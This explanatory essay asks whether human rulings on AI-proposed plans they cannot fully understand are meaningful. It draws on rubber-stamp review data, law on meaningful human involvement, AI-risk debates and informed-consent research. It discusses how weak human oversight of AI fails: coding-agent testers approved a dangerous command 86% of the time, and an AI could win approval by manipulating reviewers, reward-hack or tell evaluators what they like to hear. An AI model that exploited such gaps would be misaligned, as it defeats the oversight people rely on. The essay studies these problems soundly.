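# Whether people can meaningfully decide value questions they cannot fully understand

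## What makes a human ruling more than a rubber stamp?

One proposal for making advanced AI safe is that a system should *refer* unsettled value questions to people, which means bringing them the question and waiting for their answer, or *ruling*, instead of acting on values that its designers fixed in advance. A value question is about what is worth having, permitting or risking, such as whether the people who live in a valley should give it up for a reservoir. How much rain the valley will get in 2060 is a factual question. AI systems may come to make plans that the people ruling on them cannot follow. People disagree about whether a ruling would then still mean anything, and they draw on medical ethics, law, political theory and experiments with people who check the work of computers.

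### The century plan

Suppose an AI proposes to rebuild a country's food, energy and housing systems over the next hundred years. Most farming would move from fields into enclosed facilities. The power grid would depend on kinds of storage that nobody has built yet, and about a third of the population would move to new cities over three or four generations. The AI has worked out the details and asks whether to go ahead. This "century plan" is a superhuman plan, meaning an AI-made plan whose workings or effects no person could fully trace, even with time and help. Whether real plans would be that far beyond checking is contested, but this example assumes that this one is.

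A designer has reason to make the AI ask people, because any list of goals written beforehand leaves things out. A list might cover enough food, cheap power and sound houses but omit things nobody thought to mention, such as graveyards, or the wish of some families to stay where they are even when it costs everyone else money. A capable system working to the list would sacrifice whatever was missing from it. Values also change over a century, and a list drawn up in 1926 would seem strange now. The designer may have no settled answer to some questions, such as how much risk of food shortages the country should accept in the 2050s for greater security in the 2090s. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that a system can run without people only if its makers have defined in advance everything it may and may not do, and that where the definition is incomplete, somebody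 has to keep making judgments while it runs.

Manheim and Homewood warn in the same paper that a person whose job is to approve a decision a computer has in effect already made adds only "a veneer of human oversight" to an automated process. They also hold that an overseer needs a sufficient understanding of the system's inputs and outputs, how its parts interact, and how the whole responds to change. That requirement becomes a problem once plans are superhuman, because the case for referring a question to a person is strongest when the plan is new and affects everything, which is also when the person is likely to understand it least. If a minister signs the century plan because the AI has been right about everything so far, the signature adds no human judgment of the plan itself.

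### What a person may fail to grasp

Someone who says "I don't understand this plan" may be missing any of three things.

There are three things a person might not understand about a plan. The first is how it works, such as how the enclosed farms keep disease out or why the grid stays up through a windless fortnight. The second is what effects it will have, such as whether food will be cheaper in forty years and whether the old market towns will empty. The third is what those effects would mean to live with. A person can know that in 2090 few people will live within a day's journey of open farmland and still have no idea what such a life is like, or whether they would mind it.

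A person can have one of these failures without the others. An engineer might understand how the new grid works but have no view on where people will move because of it. A demographer might forecast to the nearest thousand how many people will leave the towns, but be unable to say what losing the towns would mean to somebody who grew up in one. An old farmer may know exactly what it means to leave a piece of land, but not understand how the grid works or where people will move.

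For a value question, how a plan works seems to matter less than what its effects are and what they would mean to live with. The ruling is about the effects, and if the forecast were certain, a person could weigh them without knowing what produces them. The workings still matter because some methods are objectionable in themselves, such as filling new cities by quietly making the old ones unliveable. A person who cannot follow the workings also has no independent check on the forecast and must take it from the planner. What the effects would mean to live with is the hardest to supply, because more documents will not necessarily convey it.

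### Measuring a rubber stamp

An approval is a *rubber stamp* if the reviewer would have given it whether or not the plan was acceptable by their own values. It may be one even after six months of hearings, and a quick approval may be a good ruling if the same person would have rejected a bad plan. The useful measure is therefore the reviewer's *discrimination*, meaning how much more likely they are to approve an acceptable plan than an unacceptable one.

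Two hypothetical reviewers judge the same 1,000 plans, 50 of which are unacceptable. The lenient reviewer approves 98% of the acceptable plans and 90% of the unacceptable ones, while the stricter reviewer approves 95% and 20%, respectively.

| | Acceptable plans approved (of 950) | Unacceptable plans approved (of 50) | Unacceptable share of all approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 950 | 50 | 5.0% |
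| Lenient reviewer | 931 | 45 | 4.6% |
| Stricter reviewer | about 903 | 10 | 1.1% |

The lenient reviewer rejects 24 of a thousand plans, and the country is hardly safer than it would be without review. The stricter reviewer stops 40 of the 50 bad plans but also blocks about 47 good ones. If a reviewer approves a share *g* of good plans and a share *b* of bad ones, review multiplies the ratio of bad plans to good ones by *b/g*. In the table, that factor is 0.92 for the lenient reviewer and 0.21 for the stricter one. When *b* equals *g*, the factor is 1 and review leaves the ratio unchanged, however many plans the reviewer rejects.

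An approval rate alone therefore shows little. A perfect reviewer would approve exactly 95% of these plans, but someone who rolled a twenty-sided die and refused only on a 1 would also approve 95% on average. Discrimination describes a reviewer's decisions across many cases, and the century plan comes up only once. For that plan, we have to ask whether anything in the process would have led these people to refuse it if it had been one they would hate.

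The arithmetic assumes that each plan is acceptable or unacceptable before anyone reviews it. An unacceptable plan is defined as one that the approver would reject if they understood it. Nobody would dispute that a command that wipes a company's database fits this definition, but people would immediately disagree about the century plan. A minister who spent thirty years learning the plan might end up with different tastes, perhaps the planner's. Two citizens who start with the same values could learn the same facts and reach opposite conclusions. And if no person can understand the plan, it is unclear whether there is any fact about what someone who understood it would decide. Regret is another possible test, but people born in the new cities will have grown used to them, so their contentment would be weaker evidence that the plan was acceptable than it seems.

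To measure *b*, an experimenter must slip in some plans that people can already recognise as bad. Missing these plans suggests the reviewer is unreliable, but a reviewer who catches them may still miss bad plans of a kind that nobody knows how to recognise.

### Review in name only

It is easy to find reviewers who approve nearly everything, but harder to find evidence that they fail to distinguish cases that deserve approval from those that don't. Three documented cases differ considerably in how much of this evidence they provide.

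Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help each person could apply for. Clerks could override the program, but *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, reports that they accepted its choice in 99.4% of cases. That approval rate alone doesn't show how much judgment the clerks exercised. It is also surprising given an official evaluation, cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), in which 44% of job-centre staff called the program useless for their daily work. Clerks had to give a reason for overriding the program but not for agreeing with it, which may explain some of the agreement. GISWatch also found that many clerks treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker, while others treated its result as one part of a wider assessment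 and sometimes adjusted the profile to suit the person. Some clerks also steered the result through the answers they typed in, and a count of overrides misses that kind of disagreement.

The American health insurer Cigna is a clearer case, because the evidence there concerns what the reviewers looked at. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that a Cigna algorithm compared each claim with a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for a given diagnosis, and that company doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches. Over two months of 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000. Former employees told the reporters that the doctors saw no patient records. If so, the doctors' skill could not have made a difference, because a doctor who never opens the file cannot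 tell a sound denial from a wrong one, and *b* must equal *g*. Cigna refused to pay for one patient's $350 blood test. The patient, himself a physician, kept appealing until an outside doctor, seven months after the test, read his record and found the test justified. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal. The company called the reporting "biased and incomplete", denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and described the system as a way to speed up payment.

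The third case comes closest to measuring discrimination directly. Coding agents are AI programs that write and run software on a user's machine, and many ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its own agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are surely harmless, so again the approval rate doesn't show whether users can tell safe requests from dangerous ones. The company also had a research vendor run 1,053 paid testers through coding sessions in which a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

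With *g* at 97% and *b* at 86.4%, the rule above implies that a stream of commands that is 5% bad before review is about 4.5% bad afterwards, almost the same as for the lenient reviewer in the table. At the late-session rate, it is 4.9% bad. The estimate is rough because the two rates come from different people and the testers had no code of their own at stake. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Still, a professional could have recognised these commands as dangerous by reading them, so the reviewers failed through inattention. With the century plan, reviewers would also fail to understand what they were approving.

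The same source, however, reports that users reject 39% of plans when the agent asks them to approve a whole plan instead of a single command. Like an approval rate, this rate doesn't prove that users are telling good proposals from bad ones, but it does suggest that people engage more with a few large questions than with hundreds of small ones.

Human review of a machine's recommendations need not be nominal. Child-welfare workers who used a risk-scoring tool to decide which reports to investigate followed its recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had information about the family besides the score. Such independent knowledge may not last, however. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a commentary from July 2026, argues that people learn to check work by doing it themselves, so the skill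 fades once a machine takes over. On that view, reviewers would get worse over the years at telling good recommendations from bad ones, even if the rules and their good faith stayed the same.

### The legal test of meaningful involvement

Data-protection law has had to distinguish human decisions from rubber stamps. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation could evade the restriction by hiring someone to press a button, so regulators had to define what counts as human involvement. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), written by the EU's advisory body on data protection, give the example of an online loan. A bank employee who uses a computed profile to help decide on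 the loan has made a human decision, but the decision is solely automated if the algorithm makes it and the applicant gets the answer without any prior and meaningful assessment by a person. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), repeats the guidelines' rule against "fabricating human involvement". Someone who routinely applies machine-made profiles without any actual influence on the result does not count. For oversight to be more than a token gesture, the person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

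Britain has since put the idea into statute. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging the matter must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, fills in the phrase. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the reviewer should:

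- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

This applies to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system does not count either, because it happens long before any actual decision. The case for referring value questions to people rests on a similar idea, that what the designers once intended cannot replace a person's judgment of the matter at hand. Compliance seems patchy. Chambers and Partners, a legal publisher, reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers and found that many probably rely on solely automated decisions in recruitment, without meaningful human involvement.

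Cigna's batches would fail the ICO's criteria, if the former employees described them correctly. The criteria are less useful for the coding testers, who saw each command before it ran, had full power to refuse it and knew the trade, but 86% of whom still approved the dangerous one. The criteria describe the conditions under which a person could tell bad cases from good ones, but only a test with known bad cases can show whether the person does.

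The law covers decisions about individuals, but if the list is applied by analogy to the century plan, it is too demanding. A parliament could easily meet the conditions on timing and authority. But no parliament could take into account all the factors behind a plan whose reasoning nobody can trace. On a strict reading, its vote would therefore count as no human involvement at all, however long the members debated and however sincere they were.

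## Why might people be unable to judge a superhuman plan?

By assumption, people can't check the century plan. Some writers on AI risk think people also couldn't check any other plan worth asking a very capable AI for, even with more time and better staff. Others think people can judge far more than they could invent. The dispute mixes claims about whether people can predict a plan's effects with claims about whether they can know if those effects would be good.

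### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, made a well-known case against checking in "AGI Ruin", his 2022 list of reasons to expect that such an AI would kill everyone. Several items on the list concern whether people can judge an AI's proposals. As numbered premises, they run roughly as follows:

1. An AI that is smarter than people in some domain considers options they never think of, and they can neither follow its whole search nor foresee everything its proposals would cause.
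2. Its proposals take effect through a world that people only partly know.
3. So people cannot tell by inspecting a proposal whether its consequences will be good.
4. A plan that people could not have made themselves depends on facts they lack. An AI whose plans they could trace in full, down to every effect, would be no better than they are in that domain, and probably worse.
5. So the plans for which people most need the AI are plans they cannot check.

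Yudkowsky gives the example of someone in the thirteenth century who receives a correct design for an air conditioner. That person could still not see why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody had yet discovered. He applies this to minds, which people also understand poorly. An AI might win a reviewer's approval by a method that the reviewer could read from start to finish without seeing how it worked. This complicates referring questions to people, because a plan can affect the people who judge it.

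The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which seems too strong. A club chess player who would never have found a grandmaster's winning move can often see why it wins once somebody plays out the next few moves. Yudkowsky's premise covers *all* the effects, and nobody can trace all the effects of even a new bus route, but a reviewer needs only the ones that would change the ruling. Yudkowsky is strict because he is discussing a single enormous action, proposed by a system that may be trying to deceive its makers, where one mistake could mean extinction. A reviewer could settle for knowing much less if the planner were honest and the plan could be undone.

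### Predicting effects and evaluating them

The medieval owner of the air conditioner could not have predicted what it would do, but he could have judged it after an hour in a cool room in August. In the twentieth century, gases from refrigerators and air conditioners also thinned the ozone layer, letting more of the sunlight that causes skin cancer reach the ground. Nobody in 1250 could have forecast this, but if a truthful visitor had told the owner that such machines would give some of his descendants fatal growths on the skin, he could have judged that too.

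People might be unable to judge a superhuman plan because they cannot predict its effects, or because they could not evaluate those effects even if someone described them truthfully. An honest and accurate forecaster would solve the first problem but not the second, and people would still need a way to tell that the forecaster is honest and accurate. Yudkowsky's premises support the claim about prediction but give little support to the claim about evaluation.

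### Conitzer's ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer makes the fuller case that people could not evaluate some options at all. He argues that a superintelligent AI, one far more intelligent than people across the board, would have options to which human concepts are "an awkward fit at best". He can't give an example, because humans can conceive of any option that a human author can describe. So he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and that the humans do what the ants want, as the ants' own concepts define it. Seven short "memoirs" by these humans show different forms of the arrangement. Each time, Conitzer grants that the technique works and asks whether the result would be any good for the ants.

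The humans in the first memoir represent an AI that does only the jobs its owners can name. They build bridges for ant colonies and spear anteaters, tasks the ants have concepts for, but they never study disease. When an epidemic comes, the humans don't know what to do or whether it calls for a response, and they carry on with their work while colonies collapse.

In the second memoir, the humans have more freedom, and their goal is the satisfaction of killing an anteater near a colony. They breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, release them beside the ants and spear them, sometimes too late. AI researchers call this reward hacking, where a system pursues a measure of its makers' goal in a way that damages the goal itself. In the usual stories, such as the AI that turns everything into paperclips, people can see afterwards what they got wrong. The ants can't, because nobody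 could explain an anteater farm to them.

In the next three memoirs, the humans work under restrictions meant to prevent such disasters, and each time a fungus kills the ants. In the third, the humans can study whatever they like, but they help the ants only in the old ways, like an AI that learned by copying demonstrations. They identify the fungus but keep building bridges. In the fourth, they may inform the ants but not act, like an AI that only answers questions. They tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection. In the fifth, they may act on their own theories as long as the ants would recognise each action. They lead infected ants away from the nest, but they aren't allowed to use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies die.

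In the sixth memoir, the things ants care about most are off limits, and everything else may be changed. The Ant Hill is sacred, so the ants stay on Earth in hills that nobody may alter, while humans fill Mars and then other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting them. The ants don't know what a planet is. Conitzer wonders whether they might have liked to live on a few, even in slightly different hills, but the arrangement doesn't allow that.

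In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It has decided that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop faster. The Council corresponds to an AI that is unsure what people want and infers it from their behaviour. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could grasp relativity would no longer be the same sort of creature. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

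The Council gave up on asking the ants directly long ago. It could only ask them about near-light travel in terms of food, predators and nests, and the ants would then be answering a different question. The fifth memoir also shows a problem with the seemingly cautious rule that people should refuse anything they cannot evaluate. The rule might prevent the anteater farms, but it would also rule out the antifungal.

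It is hard to say how far this applies to people. Ants cannot build new concepts out of old ones, whereas people have acquired "infection" and "planet" within recorded history and now teach both to children. Conitzer replies that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can understand, since a century of work has not produced a good intuitive picture of it. But people without that picture easily decided that they wanted electronics based on the theory. Most of the century plan also concerns familiar things such as farms, power stations and towns, so the main difficulties would be predicting its results and imagining what the new life would be like. Some part of the plan might fit no human concept, but Conitzer's argument implies that nobody could give an example in advance, so this part of his case is hard to support or refute.

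### Is checking easier than finding?

The most direct reply to Yudkowsky is that people can check work they could not have done. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the opposite view "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He appeals to experience in research and development, where he thinks checking a solution is much easier than finding one in virtually every field. For example, a buyer who could never design a computer chip can run programs on one and time them. Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* extends the claim to academic research, including research on AI safety.

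Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, gives Christiano's view close to no chance of being right, citing ordinary household objects as evidence. If he picked one at random, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would expect to find a flaw that he had never noticed and would have paid to fix. Buyers don't know to look for such flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He and Christiano have argued at length about one such product, the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows air from the room out of the window, and warm air then leaks in from outside to replace it. The buyer feels cold air at the vent and may never notice the leak.

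A commenter under Wentworth's essay had the opposite experience, finding on looking into popular products that most of the surprises were good ones, clever features that a buyer had neither the time to understand nor the ability to invent. Neither Wentworth nor the commenter gives a count, so both are reporting impressions. Both could be right, because a product can be well worth buying and still have a fault that the buyer will never find. Such a fault hardly matters for most purchases, but it would matter a great deal if the century plan hid a crop disease that could spread through every enclosed farm in the same month.

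A plan is even harder to check when whoever proposes it is dishonest, because the faults will be where the people checking don't look. Christiano suggests training AI systems to find compelling objections to one another's proposals, and others would split a plan into parts small enough for people to check. Either method might narrow the gap between what people and the AI can predict.

Both sides mostly assume that the checker would recognise a good result, which is reasonable for a chip. But Christiano, the main critic of the claim about prediction, doesn't always assume this. In a footnote to the same reply, he lists difficulties he takes seriously, including that some bad actions have no consequences that people could recognise until many years later. By then, the world may be too complex for people living today to judge whether those consequences are good or bad. He therefore accepts that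 something like the claim about evaluation could come true.

### Relying on things nobody understands

People already stake their lives on things they can't explain. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about how the drugs remove consciousness. A patient who agrees to an anaesthetic relies on its track record. Millions of people have had the drug, doctors have counted how many were harmed, and everyone involved understands the difference between waking up after an operation and not waking up.

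That reply works well against the claim about prediction if a record exists. A record needs repeated trials, failures that people survive and can learn from, and results that arrive soon enough to be useful. To test part of the century plan, a country could build one district of enclosed farms, run it for ten years and learn a good deal about crop disease. It would learn much less about how a society changes over four generations, because testing that would take as long as the plan itself. Yudkowsky's case is harder, since he thinks the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI would leave nobody to learn from it.

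Zvi Mowshowitz shares his general worry but is less strict about human error. In a commentary on "AGI Ruin", Mowshowitz considers an AI that tells its human evaluators what they like to hear, including some wrong answers. He points out that politicians do this too and that societies often survive it, though much depends on how heavily people rely on the answers. In his view, a reviewer who is only moderately good at telling right answers from wrong ones could still be worth having.

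A drug's track record does not help people judge whether its results are worth having. Patients can weigh a small risk of death against a painless operation because they have a fair idea of what both mean. An ant has no such idea of near-light travel, so a thousand successful voyages would not help it decide whether to want one.

### How far ahead the planner would be

The gap between AI and people may be smaller than the gap between people and ants. Conitzer thinks many alignment researchers implicitly assume this, and he describes several forms the smaller gap could take.

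In the mildest scenario Conitzer considers, AI is smarter than people at everything, but not by much. A talented person could just about reach its level in one subject after a lifetime of study, and people could still contribute usefully to decisions with a lot of effort and help. Conitzer finds this hard to believe, partly because humans appeared so recently that it would be odd if they were already close to the limit of intelligence. He takes more seriously the possibility of an AI that has a few overwhelming abilities, such as engineering organisms very fast, but otherwise has a patchy understanding of the world. He also considers an AI that imitates people well enough to be dangerous without understanding much, and one that is not superintelligent but could build a successor that is.

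The remaining possibility is that an AI might surpass people in every intellectual respect and still not know what it is like to be a person, like a scientist who knows all the physics of colour but has never seen red. People would then have information that the planner lacked, so asking them would be useful as well as courteous, provided that the question concerned something they could relate to their own lives.

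Christiano reaches a similarly moderate view for different reasons. He expects AI to transform the world through speed and low cost well before it understands much that people don't, and he thinks its science may proceed in ways human scientists would recognise. If so, people could in principle read the planner's reasoning, and the difficulty would be its volume.

### Mathematics in 2026

Events in mathematics fit Christiano's picture fairly well. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check,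 with no paper for people to read. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read ten pages an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need more than twelve years to finish them. The ideas don't seem alien, however. Torres cites a number theorist who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

The volunteers who maintain Lean and its library of formal mathematics certified the proof the next day. They had to confirm that the formal statement matched the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that it did not exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step. A Chinese news report, 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), adds that dozens of researchers compiled the code separately, that several independently written checkers accepted it, and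 that number theorists had repeatedly reviewed the formal statement beforehand. None of these checks required anyone to understand the proof, and distilling its ideas will probably take years.

Many mathematicians had already objected to accepting results in this way. Two months earlier, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (2026) had written in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim of conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new insight, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, said that mathematicians risk losing direct experience of understanding. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees with *A Severe Misalignment*. In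 Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he accepts that understanding is the point but argues that its form keeps changing. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which people wrote over several decades and thousands of pages, is already more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

In the century plan, the effects correspond to the theorem and the workings to the proof. Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof without following it because they knew exactly what it proved. Similarly, a minister could accept the plan without understanding its workings if something as reliable as Lean verified its effects and the minister understood them. The medallists' objection also applies to the plan. Citizens who received the right plan without knowing why it suited them would struggle to notice when it stopped suiting them.

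### Why values have no proof checker

Lean lets mathematicians focus on one short statement they understand instead of worrying about 17 million lines of code. To do the same for the century plan, someone would have to define just as exactly what makes a plan acceptable. Another comment under Wentworth's essay shows how hard this is with a much smaller decision. Suppose an AI gives a shopper a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is best by the shopper's own long-term values. Every step may be valid, but the proof has to start from assumptions about those values, and the shopper doesn't know their own values well enough to tell whether the assumptions are correct.

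A country is in a worse position than the shopper because its citizens also disagree with one another. If they could write a complete and exact statement of what they valued, the AI could test each plan against it and would have little left to ask them. The AI has to ask people because nobody knows how to write such a statement without leaving out things they value, such as the graveyards.

The proof would also need premises about the world. Lean can show that a conclusion follows from a model of the climate, the grid and the population, but not that the model is true. Mathematics mostly avoids this problem because its objects are set by definition.

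One might instead train an AI on thousands of human judgments and use it as the checker. But people make errors when they judge, and Christiano points out that a system that learns to predict their judgments will eventually learn the errors too. It would then approve the bad plans that people would have approved. Such mistakes are also hard to discover later. A comment under *Can we safely automate alignment research* contrasts AI's capabilities, which have fairly objective measures such as revenue, with its alignment, which only fallible human judgment can assess. If the country misjudged whether to give up its market towns, no measurement would reveal the mistake in the way that harvest time reveals a wrong harvest forecast.

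People could still check parts of a superhuman plan. For instance, they could require that no region's food reserve ever fall below ninety days' supply, and a computer could test whether the plan meets that condition within a given model. They would fully understand the condition, but they would still have to decide whether ninety days is enough, and whether they want a plan that passes this test and fifty others like it.

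## How much do patients understand of what they consent to?

A patient who agrees to an operation approves a plan that somebody else made and understands better. Doctors need the patient's *informed consent*, which is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily after learning and understanding what matters to the choice. For decades, researchers have questioned patients about what they agreed to, so medicine has an unusually long record of how well people understand the plans they approve.

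### What doctors must disclose

In February 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old FBI typist, had spinal surgery for back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, did not tell him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. A day later Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence testified that mentioning the risk would have been bad practice, since it might frighten patients away from surgery they needed.

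In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that the choice about treatment belongs to the patient, so doctors must disclose every *material* risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant in deciding. The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), after an obstetrician had not told a diabetic woman that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during birth. The court added that a doctor must also consider what the particular patient would find significant, and that overwhelming the patient with technical information does not fulfil the duty to disclose.

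But disclosing information is different from making sure the patient understands it. The D.C. Circuit explained in a footnote that a doctor who makes a reasonable effort to convey the information has met the legal duty, even if the patient "may not fully grasp it". Doctors only had to explain in plain words the options, what each might achieve and what could go wrong, and the court thought that only an exceptional patient would fail to follow this at least roughly.

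### What patients know after signing

The court seems to have been too optimistic. Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials. Across 103 studies published up to October 2013, about 76% of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time and 67% understood the risks and side effects, but only 55% could name at least one risk. Around half understood randomisation, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, and a similar share understood that a placebo has no active ingredient. Understanding had not improved in thirty years.

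*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the newest pooled figures, from 117 studies with 22,118 participants. These figures differ greatly from the earlier ones.

| What participants understood | Studies up to 2013 | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Their information would stay confidential | 66.2% | 97.5% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 91.4% |
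| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.3% |
| The trial was comparing treatments | 62.9% | 68.1% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 39.4% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 4.8% |

The two analyses presumably share many studies, so patients themselves probably did not change this much. The placebo figure looks especially doubtful. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that had published their questionnaires, and the lowest score for placebo in any of them was 13%. A few large studies with very poor results may have lowered the newer average.

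Results also vary widely between and within studies. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska report that 10% of patients understood randomisation in an Argentine study of people with rheumatic disease, compared with 96% in one group of Americans considering an HIV vaccine trial. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85% of urban participants knew that taking part was voluntary, but only 21% of rural participants did.

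Some of this variation comes from the tests. Faisal, Wade and colleagues examined 148 studies in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (2026) and found only three tests with high-quality evidence that they measure understanding reliably. The most widely used questionnaire was not one of them. Many tests measure memory as much as understanding. One Canadian study, for example, questioned some people five years after they consented. When Italian researchers let participants consult the consent form while answering, everyone in one group got the question about risks right.

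The evidence for surgery is thinner but no more encouraging. Falagas, Korbila and colleagues (2009), in *Informed consent*, found adequate overall understanding in 6 of 21 studies (29%) and adequate understanding of the risks in 5 of 14. These figures count studies, so they don't mean that 29% of surgical patients understood their operation. The exact percentages in this literature aren't very reliable, but the evidence gives little support to the idea that most patients understand most of what they sign.

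Patients are also poor judges of their own understanding. In the Argentine study, 51% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% showed high knowledge when tested. If the minister in charge of the century plan said she had read and understood the briefing, her statement would be weak evidence that she understood it.

### Mistakes about what a treatment is for

A patient who misunderstands placebos does not understand how a trial works, but this might not matter much if they know the trial's possible benefits and harms. Mistakes about the benefits are more worrying, because patients are then weighing the risks against a benefit that may not exist.

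The *therapeutic misconception* is the mistaken assumption that a study, like ordinary medical care, is arranged for the participant's own benefit. A doctor normally picks the treatment that seems best for the patient, but a randomised trial assigns treatment by chance and may limit later changes to it, because the trial's purpose is to learn something that will help future patients. Around 62% of participants in the studies up to 2013 did not have this misconception, although the researchers defined it rather loosely, as not realising that success was uncertain.

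People can know the formal facts about a trial and still make this mistake. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe an American study of 50 cancer patients who all knew they were taking part in research. Nine in ten knew they could leave, but only one in five understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried extra risks. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* found a similar pattern among 80 men who had been offered a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer. More than 80% knew that the trial compared two treatments and assigned them at random, but fewer than half answered correctly about its risks or its unproven nature.

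The same kind of error occurs in ordinary treatment. Jane Weeks and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,193 Americans who were receiving chemotherapy for lung or bowel cancer that had already spread. Chemotherapy can extend life and relieve symptoms at that stage, but it almost never cures. Yet 69% of the lung cancer patients and 81% of the bowel cancer patients did not report understanding that a cure was "not at all likely". Even patients who thought a cure "a little likely" counted as mistaken, and some people may have been expressing hope. Patients who rated their doctor's communication most highly were more likely to be wrong, perhaps because doctors who leave room for hope seem to communicate better.

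Michael Rothberg and colleagues (2010) studied 153 patients with stable angina, chest pain that comes on predictably with exertion. The patients had agreed to an examination of their heart arteries and, if needed, a procedure to widen them, usually with a small tube called a stent. Trials had found that stents relieve such patients' pain but do not prevent heart attacks. But 88% believed the procedure would lower their risk of a heart attack. Their cardiologists were much less likely to believe this.

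Someone might reasonably accept a procedure to prevent a heart attack but refuse it if it would only ease mild chest pain. These patients had agreed to an operation that would not provide the main benefit they expected from it. If citizens approved the century plan because they thought it would prevent famine, when it would actually make food slightly cheaper, their ruling would have the same flaw.

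### What improves understanding

Consent forms are often badly written, and rewriting them helps. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) tested 14-page and 3-page versions of the 21-page form from a real trial of a stroke drug. Both versions used simpler words, shorter sentences and tables. The researchers randomly gave one of the three forms to each of 334 American adults, asked them to imagine they were deciding whether to join the trial, and asked them 14 questions about it.

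Readers of the original form answered 65.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 79.3% for the 14-page version and 69.3% for the 3-page one. The difference was especially large for the drug's most common risk, which 31% of people could identify after reading the original and 68% after reading the 14-page form. The 3-page form did not do significantly better overall than the original, so cutting text helps only up to a point. About 95% of readers felt well informed or very well informed, and this hardly varied between the three forms, even though comprehension did.

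Conversation helps too. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent that had been tested in randomised trials, and found that better forms and longer discussions were the most effective. For treatment outside research, the most promising method is *teach-back*, in which the patient explains the plan in their own words and the clinician corrects any errors and checks again. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which understanding improved in all three trials of discussions with teach-back or a similar test, in 11 of 13 trials of interactive digital tools, and in only 6 of 14 trials of ordinary leaflets and other written material. But three trials are few, and nearly half of the studies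 in that review had a high risk of bias.

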